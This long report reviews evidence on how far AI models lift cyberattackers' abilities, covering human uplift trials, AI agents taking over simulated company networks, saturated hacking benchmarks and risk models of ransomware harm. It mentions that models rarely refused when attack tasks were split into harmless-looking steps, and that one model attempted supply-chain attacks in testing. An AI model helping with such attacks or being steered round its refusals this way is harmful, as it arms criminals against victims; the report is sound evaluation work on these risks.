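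The best single estimate from RAND's trial is that chatbots gave novices an 18-point gain. A trial of this size has less than an even chance of detecting a real gain that large, so its result is not proof that chatbots don't help novices.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the random error in both estimates. If the technical participants went from 60% to 65%, the novices' gain would be 13 points larger, but the interval around that difference would run from about −17 to +43, so the technical participants could well have gained more. To detect a 13-point difference in uplift reliably, RAND would have needed about 430 people in each of the four groups, or around 1,700 in all. Aguirre and colleagues call their evidence for higher uplift among novices "limited", which seems right.

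### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think the AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an "execution" boost that would have helped equally with every task.

This is plausible because a chatbot can explain what a hacking tool's output means and what to try first. Without that help, someone who has never used such a tool may well give up within the hour.

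*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes something similar in a single student who used a hacking agent for almost a year. She had never hacked before, and early on the agent helped her mainly by giving her an overview, structure and guidance. She had about six years' experience running computer systems, so she wasn't a typical novice, and she was one of the paper's two authors. Her account makes RAND's explanation more plausible but doesn't show how common the effect is.

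The help may have faded after the first questions partly because novices don't know what to ask. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave an AI assistant to 41 people in a 24-hour university hacking contest and read the resulting 2,299 chat messages. Poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than limits in the model's reasoning did. Novices left out technical details, and some repeated the same question in the hope of a better answer. Participants who knew little about hacking but had a lot of practice with AI got competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI practice solved few challenges.

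Tang and colleagues had no group without AI, so they couldn't measure uplift. But if prompting is the bottleneck, novices will gain more as they get used to AI, even if the models stay the same. They would also gain from an agent that needs fewer prompts.

For ransomware, AI's help with getting started matters mainly because it could increase the number of attackers. It is less useful to criminals who have already started and can buy access to a network. The scarce skill is working inside the network after that, and AI seems to have helped the novices in RAND's trial less after the opening questions.

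Novices can't buy motivation from brokers, though, and one who keeps going for a month instead of giving up on the first evening may learn the skills they lack. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. Their results support that advice better than they would support a warning about novices suddenly becoming experts.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

Other studies don't settle this, partly because they gave people different kinds of AI. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each and randomly chose which of the two came with AI help. AI raised the novices' comprehension rate by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the AI's invented answers sometimes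 misled them when they were looking for security flaws.

This is the clearest case of AI closing a skill gap, but it concerns understanding code, which is only one ingredient of an attack. The novices weren't beginners off the street either. Basque and colleagues mostly recruited people who had used AI for reverse engineering before, including students who had taken courses in malware analysis. (RAND's isn't the only study of attack tasks with novices. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices took part, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.)

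An agent helped experts a great deal in a November 2026 study. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in computer systems by breaking into them with permission. They paired testers of similar experience and randomly gave one tester in each pair an agent that combined the Claude Code software with a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company.

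The testers with AI scored an average of 66 points for the weaknesses they found, against 27 for those without. The tester with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, a split that would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI found weaknesses in the company's internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without. This result matters more for ransomware, because getting from the outer systems to the inner ones is much closer to the scarce skill than anything in RAND's opening questions. The AI cost about $7.50 per tester.

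Yu and colleagues had half as many people per group as the worked example above, but the effect was large enough to give a clear result. AI raised the share of participants who reached the internal network by 50 percentage points, with an interval from about 24 to 76 if the two groups are treated as independent. A trial of 40 people is enough to show an effect this large, but may be too small to show a moderate one.

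Expertise still helped. The best score, 158, came from a tester without AI, and the best with AI was 135. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone on the same network. It scored 76, more than the average tester with AI, but never got into the internal network. People contributed by choosing which leads to follow and when to drop one, which a novice might do badly. The study included no novices, so it can't show whether they would have gained more or less than the experts.

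Yu and colleagues used a newer model than RAND did, and they gave credit for partial progress, while RAND's headline figures count finished attacks. Either of these differences, or the use of agents instead of chatbots, could explain why their effect was larger, so these studies don't establish that chatbots help novices and agents help experts. Yu and colleagues' result does show that experts can gain more than a little from AI when hacking.

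### Hack The Box's competition

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, reports much bigger numbers. Its March 2026 report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. All the teams attempted the same 36 challenges over three days in November 2025.

The company's press release credited AI with 1.4 times the output across all teams and "up to 4.1x more output for elite teams". These figures are really about speed. Hack The Box took the median time to solve each challenge among the teams that solved it. It also compared the share of challenges that teams solved, and on that measure the pattern is reversed:

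| Teams compared | AI teams' speed relative to human-only teams | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Top 10% | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 4.1 times | 1.69 times |

The competition is weak evidence on whether AI mostly helps experts or beginners, because the teams themselves chose whether to use it. The speeds fit the view that it mostly helps experts, while the solve rates fit the view that it mostly helps beginners.

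Of the 958 human-only teams that attempted a challenge in the hacking competition, 517 never solved one, compared with 33 of the 120 AI teams. The AI probably accounts for some of that gap, but so does the difference between people who prepared and people who tried briefly and left. Connecting an AI agent to the competition takes some skill and motivation, while entering as a human-only team doesn't. When Hack The Box counted only teams that had solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, which reduced the ratio from 3.2 to 1.7.

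The word "elite" causes another problem. Hack The Box ranked teams by how they did in this competition, not by how good they were beforehand. A mediocre team that AI carried into the top 5% counts as elite, so the table can't show what AI does for people who were already experts. The best teams also had little room to improve their solve rates. A team that could solve 60% of the challenges unaided can't do more than 1.67 times better, whatever tools it has. (The top human-only team solved all 36, and the top AI team solved 32.)

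According to the Hack The Box press release, lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than their human-only counterparts, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. This is harder to explain by self-selection, because if keen and well-prepared people were more likely to choose AI, you'd expect AI teams to be faster at every level. The slowdown is some evidence that weak users waste time with agents, as Tang and colleagues saw with a chat assistant.

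In Hack The Box's 2026 competition for corporate teams, AI agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams. The company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* notes that this doesn't prove the agents made those teams better. The same caution applies to the 2025 figures, which the company presents with much more confidence. Hack The Box recommends that employers respond by training their staff, and it sells such training.

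### What these trials miss

Eight hours is short even by RAND's own scale of attackers, which allows several days for the lowest level, the amateur. Real criminals can practise for weeks, and the prospect of a ransom motivates them more than a volunteer's fee would. It isn't obvious how more time and motivation would change uplift, because the control group would also improve with practice. Some of RAND's onboarding effect may come from AI keeping bored or discouraged people going, which a determined criminal needs less.

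*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that gave participants much more time. Researchers randomly assigned novices to do a set of laboratory tasks with either AI or just the internet, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. AI made no substantial difference to how many people completed the work, though it helped modestly with intermediate steps. This is similar to RAND's result, which suggests that short sessions weren't the only reason for RAND's weak numbers. The comparison is limited, however, because lab work demands manual skill that hacking doesn't.

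A trial in which participants can't buy from a criminal market can overstate uplift, but it can also miss it. RAND's main measure required people to finish the whole chain. If AI got a novice through every step but one, the novice would fail the trial with or without AI, and the measure would show no uplift. But if a criminal market sold the missing step for $100, the same novice could complete a real attack, though only with AI's help on the other steps.

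Practice systems also lack active defenders. A company's security team may notice an intruder and lock them out, and a novice who spends hours on trial and error is easy to notice. Sperisen and colleagues therefore argue that future tests need active defenders, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders would presumably lower everyone's success rate. They would also make speed more important, and RAND's estimates, though uncertain, suggest that novices work faster with AI.

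The most serious problem is that the results came out after newer models had replaced the ones tested. RAND's participants used models available in August 2025, and RAND published on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen and colleagues reported that a publicly available agent had solved all the same challenges. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

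The biology trial has become dated in the same way. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better models can fix wrong advice, but not the lack of hands-on experience to which researchers had attributed much of the novices' difficulty.

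*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials and describes some emerging remedies, including standard sets of tasks that researchers can reuse. People without AI don't get much better at hacking from one year to the next, so with a fixed set of tasks, researchers could keep an old control group's results and recruit new people only to try the latest model. They would lose some of the protection of random assignment, since the new recruits might differ from the old ones, but they could publish while people were still using the model.

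## Tests of agents: can the AI supply the missing skill?

Hardly anyone in RAND's human trial finished the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in fees. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge.

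In the human trial by Aguirre and colleagues, people with AI failed at the harder chains, possibly because the tasks were too hard for AI. By April 2026 the tasks were clearly not too hard for AI, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice with an agent could do now. It is still decent evidence about people using the chatbots of August 2025.

Sperisen and colleagues used newer models and also let the AI run commands itself, so their result can't show which change mattered more. The answer makes no practical difference to a criminal in late 2026, since agents come with the newer models anyway.

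### Why solving the challenges isn't uplift

Researchers operated Claude Code, rather than novices randomly assigned to use it. The researchers had already run a trial with these challenges, knew that each one had a solution, and could recognise a process that had hung. They presumably had hacking knowledge, although their prompts contained none.

A real novice might give the agent a vague goal, stop it too early or believe it when it wrongly reports success. Hack The Box's weaker teams were slower with agents than without them. Anthropic found that in ordinary work with Claude Code, people who understood the problem better got better work from the agent, although experts did only modestly better than people of intermediate skill. Cisco's threat research arm, Talos, describes a wider gap among attackers. Some use AI to make tools that do little and that they can hardly update, while sophisticated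 attackers build "highly effective platforms for compromise".

Sperisen and colleagues are more confident. They say anyone who can install Claude Code could solve the challenges, and point out that a chatbot can help with the installation. This prediction may well be right, but they didn't test it on novices.

During the test, one model used progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved it time and money. At least some of the low cost may therefore reflect a head start. The researchers consider this relevant to real crime, because an agent could exploit a system that a victim had only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

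A proper trial of novices with agents could be small, because almost nobody finishes the harder challenges without an agent, so nearly every success with one would count as uplift. If six of ten novices with an agent finished a challenge and none of ten without it did, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 90.

### Novices with AI-written code

*Script Kiddie Uplift* did examine help for novices, but it tested models from mid-2025 that wrote code for people to use. The researchers designed eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically attempt and divided each into steps that looked harmless individually. Experts checked that the steps were feasible. The researchers then gave the steps to 10 models from four families and recorded whether the models refused and whether their code was complete enough to work.

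The models rarely refused, even though they identified the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most wrote functionally complete code. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which RAND's participants could also use, were among the models whose code was closest to ready for use. This makes it less likely that RAND's novices failed because the models couldn't write the code, and more likely that the novices had trouble asking for it, running it or deciding what to do next.

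In the human part, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, scored by the number of steps they completed. People with AI-written code completed 0.88 more steps on average than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and did better on seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis, which compared the effect task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no effect. Eight tasks are too few for a precise estimate, so the gain is reasonably clear on these tasks but much less clear for novice attacks in general.

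Weaker participants gained most. Among people who worked in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers ranked people by how they did without the code, part of this gain is probably regression to the mean, because someone who has a bad first session tends to do better in the next one whatever tools they get. But the direction of the result fits RAND's weak evidence that novices gain more than technical people.

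Neither of these studies covers much of what an extortionist does after getting into a company. A novice can complete an extra step on a practice task and still not know how to proceed inside a network with twenty machines.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill. AISI builds cyber ranges to test whether an agent can chain many steps across a network. In early 2026, most experts would have expected an agent to fail such a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as TechInformed reported.

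AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which a criminal could buy from a broker, so the range mostly tests skills that aren't for sale.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps. It was also one of the two models in RAND's re-test, so a model that could help solve every RAND challenge still got only halfway, on average, through an attack on an undefended company. This is a good reason to doubt that the RAND result shows novices could carry out whole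 ransomware attacks in spring 2026.

Later results soon weakened that reassurance. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed this simulated attack on an industrial control system. Their successors, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly completed The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

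AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. Its designers did not deliberately include an attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

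GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. Twelve runs are too few to prove that it always succeeds.

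AISI gave the models only an objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are well below the $1,000 that RAND's scale allows an amateur. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

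An agent can now supply much of the technical skill that ordinary attackers lacked, at least on a network with no active defenders. But AISI's test doesn't show that an amateur could get the same result for $168, because AISI disabled the models' safeguards and chose a precise technical objective, which a novice might not know to ask for. It also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

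The range was also easier than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Most real companies rely on cloud services, which could make them harder to attack, but they also have careless employees and forgotten old systems, which could make them easier.

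### Money, time and older models

An attacker with little skill can partly compensate by paying for a longer run. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's two earlier ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. Further steps eventually become expensive, but an attacker needs no technical knowledge to pay for them.

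Open-weight models lag somewhat behind the leading closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far through The Last Ones range as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the range, but a full run with it cost $1.19, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.5.

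If that lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in early 2027. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview. For now, a criminal who wants a model that no provider monitors has to accept less skill than the Zero Energy results suggest.

### What the Mythos evidence adds

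Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, checked these separately. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

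Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum, so any difference between them was hard to see.

It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered organisations up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

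For ordinary ransomware criminals, exploitation matters more. They mostly attack flaws that a vendor has already announced, and they seldom wait long for someone else to publish exploit code. A model that writes the code sooner saves them a few days, when more potential victims are still unpatched. It could also help with flaws for which nobody has written code. The gain is real but smaller than a "leap", because these criminals could already use other people's exploits.

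Epoch AI wrote its review in June, before GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison with GPT-5.5 is now mostly out of date. The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws still helps interpret newer scores.

### Tests that no longer tell models apart

The best models now score so close to the maximum on AISI's shorter hacking tasks that the tasks can barely measure further progress. AISI uses these tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours an expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by so much that AISI could hardly measure their time horizons.

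Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, to keep results comparable over the years. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

In June, Epoch AI valued ExploitBench, a newer benchmark that tests attacks on known flaws in a web browser's code, because models had room to improve on it. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But the model scored only 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the launch figures by the technology company noze. The model may have learned about the old flaws in training, which makes the 100% a poor measure of original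 research. Still, a model that can recall old flaws is useful to a criminal whose victims haven't patched them.

The security company Irregular still has tests hard enough to measure further progress. Working with OpenAI, it gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

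GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios. Mythos Preview had scored 29% and Mythos 5 37%, according to results Epoch AI collected. Irregular writes in *CyScenarioBench* that it built the set because older benchmarks used isolated tasks and missed the uncertainty of a real campaign, in which each step depends on the last.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Best result among these models | Room left? |
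|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's challenges | Complete attack chains set for human volunteers | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved all | No |
| AISI's shorter tasks | Find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems | Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time | Very little |
| Cybench | Solve 40 professional contest challenges | Mythos Preview reached about the maximum | No |
| CyberGym | Crash programs using 1,507 known flaws | Mythos Preview reached about the maximum | No |
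| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's code | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% | No |
| The Last Ones | Take over a weakly defended company | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed it | Very little |
| Zero Energy | Take over a hardened research network | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | Only in speed and cost |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out ten multi-stage scenarios | GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% | Yes |
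| FrontierCyber | Attack current real products | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 | Yes |

Most of the tests that models still fail are harder than anything an ordinary extortionist attempts. Criminals don't need to break into "Elite" targets when so many companies are badly defended. The tests that models already pass are closer to the work these criminals do, so those successes matter more than the remaining failures.

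### Nobody was fighting back

Tests built on known flaws resemble recent AI-assisted attacks fairly well, so the use of such flaws, though often cited as a reason to doubt that test scores reveal much about crime, is a weak objection for ransomware. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

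The lack of defenders is a more serious problem. On The Last Ones, an agent could set off any number of alarms without consequence. Zero Energy was more realistic, because automated software on its machines tried to block malicious activity. But it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the intrusion. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, so a team that was watching would have had a fair chance to notice the agent and lock it out.

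Irregular's results give some reason to think this would matter. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores on Irregular's shorter tests rose from 94% to 100% for attacks on simulated networks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% for evading detection. These tests had only 22 challenges across all three subjects, so one flat score is weak evidence. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

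Detection costs an attacker more than the AI fees do. If a criminal pays $2,000 for access to each company and $168 to run an agent there, and defenders stop nine attempts in ten, each successful takeover costs about $21,700, of which the agent accounts for only $1,680. The odds are invented and the $168 comes from a test without safeguards, but the example illustrates why defenders still matter when agents are cheap, because an attacker who is locked out loses access that cost far more than the agent did.

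This weakens the test results less for small victims than for large ones. A large company may have people watching its network at all hours, but many small companies don't, so a passive range resembles their networks more closely. A novice with an agent would therefore do best against small victims, who presumably pay smaller ransoms.

After testing Mythos Preview, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and Zero Energy's automated protection partly meets that aim. AISI has also tried frontier models on something closer to a working system. For two weeks, its own teams used them to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. But this tested how AI can help defenders, with the system's owners in charge.

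All these tests also stop well before a criminal gets paid. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden string or gaining control of a network. It doesn't have to decide which files would worry the victim, encrypt them so that they can be recovered, or negotiate. The agent in the JadePuffer attack did some of these tasks badly, and a perfect score on Zero Energy wouldn't have ruled out that weakness.

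In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued that a risk assessment must cover whether criminals adopt a model and how much harm they could do with it, as well as test the model's abilities. They found that leading models at the time readily helped with realistic hacking questions but were only moderately accurate. Models have become much more accurate since then. The argument about adoption and harm still holds, which is why some researchers combine test scores with data on real attackers and victims in risk models.

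## Turning test scores into estimates of harm

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model can test whether it takes over a simulated network, but also needs some idea of how much damage criminals would do with it. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine risk models that try to estimate that damage for different kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, led the project and took much of the method from the nuclear industry. Three of the risk models cover ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, and extortion with stolen data.

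The models' results on whether AI helps attackers a lot vary greatly with who makes the estimates, so they can't settle that question. The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Small gains multiply

Each model estimates expected yearly harm, which is the average loss in dollars that one kind of attack causes in a year:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

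An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so the probability of success is the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second for attackers who completed the first, and so on.

Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.2, attempts per attacker by 1.5, the probability of success by 1.3 and the damage per success by 1.1. Yearly harm is then multiplied by 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1 ≈ 2.6. Someone who measured only success rates would find that they had risen by 30% and might well call AI's help incremental, even though harm had more than doubled.

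Murray and colleagues divide the credit for a rise like this using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint gain among its contributors. Because the factors multiply, the method amounts to comparing the logarithms of their gains. In the illustration, extra attempts account for about 43% of the rise, better success rates for 28%, extra attackers for 19% and greater damage for 10%.

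The chances of completing each step in an attack multiply in the same way. Suppose an attack has five steps and a gang has a 60% chance of completing each. It succeeds overall 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, it succeeds 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of the time, more than twice as often. These numbers are also invented, but they show why it isn't very reassuring when trials with people find little benefit from AI. A trial the size of RAND's would usually miss a ten-point gain on a single step.

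### Estimating a world without AI

To choose their scenarios, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method of attack. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic, rare or too similar to others, and those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to write similarly detailed scenarios and look for the stages where AI would help an attacker most.

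In the small-firm ransomware scenario, gangs of about ten people, at level OC3 on RAND's scale, rent their ransomware. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through known flaws in internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt the data.

Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so the researchers started with a rough total of 700 ransomware affiliates. They assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of the gangs attacking such firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through software flaws. That gives about ten gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. According to other figures they cite, data theft occurs in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, and using one of those figures instead of the second 40% would roughly double the estimate.

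The model uses 200 attempts per gang per year, based on three estimates: about 150 from a gang's working hours, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from the need for regular income. The estimate from working hours gets the most weight. The figure from past attacks looks too high because it multiplies the number of victims per affiliate by ten for the members of a gang, although elsewhere in the model an affiliate can be a whole gang.

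The attack has nine steps that could fail, which Murray and colleagues took from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' aims and methods. They estimate each step's chance of success, from 50% for getting malicious code to run on the victim's machines to 90% for gathering files worth stealing. Multiplying the nine estimates gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds, or about one attempt in 16.

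On average, a successful attack costs the victim about $165,000 in ransom, because 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. Recovery costs another $650,000. So about four-fifths of the harm is money that the criminals never receive.

The baseline is then 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom part of this figure to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide for 2024. The two figures are close enough to suggest the total is about the right size, but this is weaker evidence for the individual factors, because an overestimate of one can cancel an underestimate of another.

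### From hacking challenges to criminal gangs

No data connect a model's test scores to the number of ransomware gangs or the size of ransoms, so Murray and colleagues asked people to judge the connection, a method called expert elicitation.

The researchers reviewed more than 20 sets of hacking tests and chose two that AI had not yet mastered. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had rewarded people for finding. Each factor in the formula depends on one of the two tests. For example, the estimates for breaking in use BountyBench, and those for encrypting files use Cybench.

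The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A typical question asked how likely a gang would be to complete a certain step if it had an AI model that could solve challenges up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and made all their estimates again.

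Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. The panel covered only small-firm ransomware. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One of the five is labelled a "Security Software Developer" but has the biography of a compliance officer. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

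The last step combines the estimates by repeated random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times (100,000 for the simulated experts on small-firm ransomware) produces a range of possible yearly losses. Because all the values in a round come from the same expert, that expert's pessimism or optimism carries through the whole calculation.

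The weakest part of the method is the link between the tests and the crimes. Neither benchmark covers social engineering (tricking or pressuring people), so Murray and colleagues use Cybench to represent skill at getting a victim to pay. They reason that some Cybench tasks involve cryptography and that strong encryption gives a gang more leverage, but they concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

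Converting scores into levels also loses information. On BountyBench, the best agent they knew of had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. These ranks add to 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, the method treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

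### What the models estimate

Murray and colleagues published full figures for ransomware attacks on small firms. The AI columns show the simulated experts' most likely values, first for AI as it was in autumn 2025 and then for AI that can solve even the hardest tasks the researchers picked from both benchmarks.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of autumn 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
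| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining more rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Average payment, if the victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
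| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

(The researchers didn't ask for new estimates for the four easiest steps, which already had success rates of at least 85%.)

The simulation's most likely loss with the AI of autumn 2025, $103 million a year, can't be compared directly with the $102 million baseline. The baseline comes from multiplying the most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution that runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. Multiplying the values in the middle column the same way gives a loss about 2.4 times the baseline, and the last column gives a little over five times. These ratios are rough, because multiplying most likely values is poor statistics, but they compare figures calculated the same way. No single step in the middle column improved by more than 11 percentage points, so most of the rise comes from small gains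 multiplying.

In the large-firm model, by contrast, estimated harm fell when the gangs got the AI of autumn 2025. These gangs have the same capability but attack companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion and hope for an average ransom of about $1 million. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. The number of gangs attacking large firms barely rose, and their successful attacks rose only modestly, while both rose clearly for small firms. The models therefore provide no clear evidence that AI lets ransomware gangs take on bigger victims.

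Some of the fall is probably an artefact of the method, as the researchers acknowledge. They draw quantities such as the number of gangs from a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline runs from 0 to 70 gangs and is most likely 10, which gives an average of 18.3. To account for AI, a simulated expert raises the most likely number to 12 but narrows the range to between 5 and 19. The average drops to 12, a third fewer gangs, although the new estimate was meant to be an increase. The simulated experts did often narrow lopsided ranges like this.

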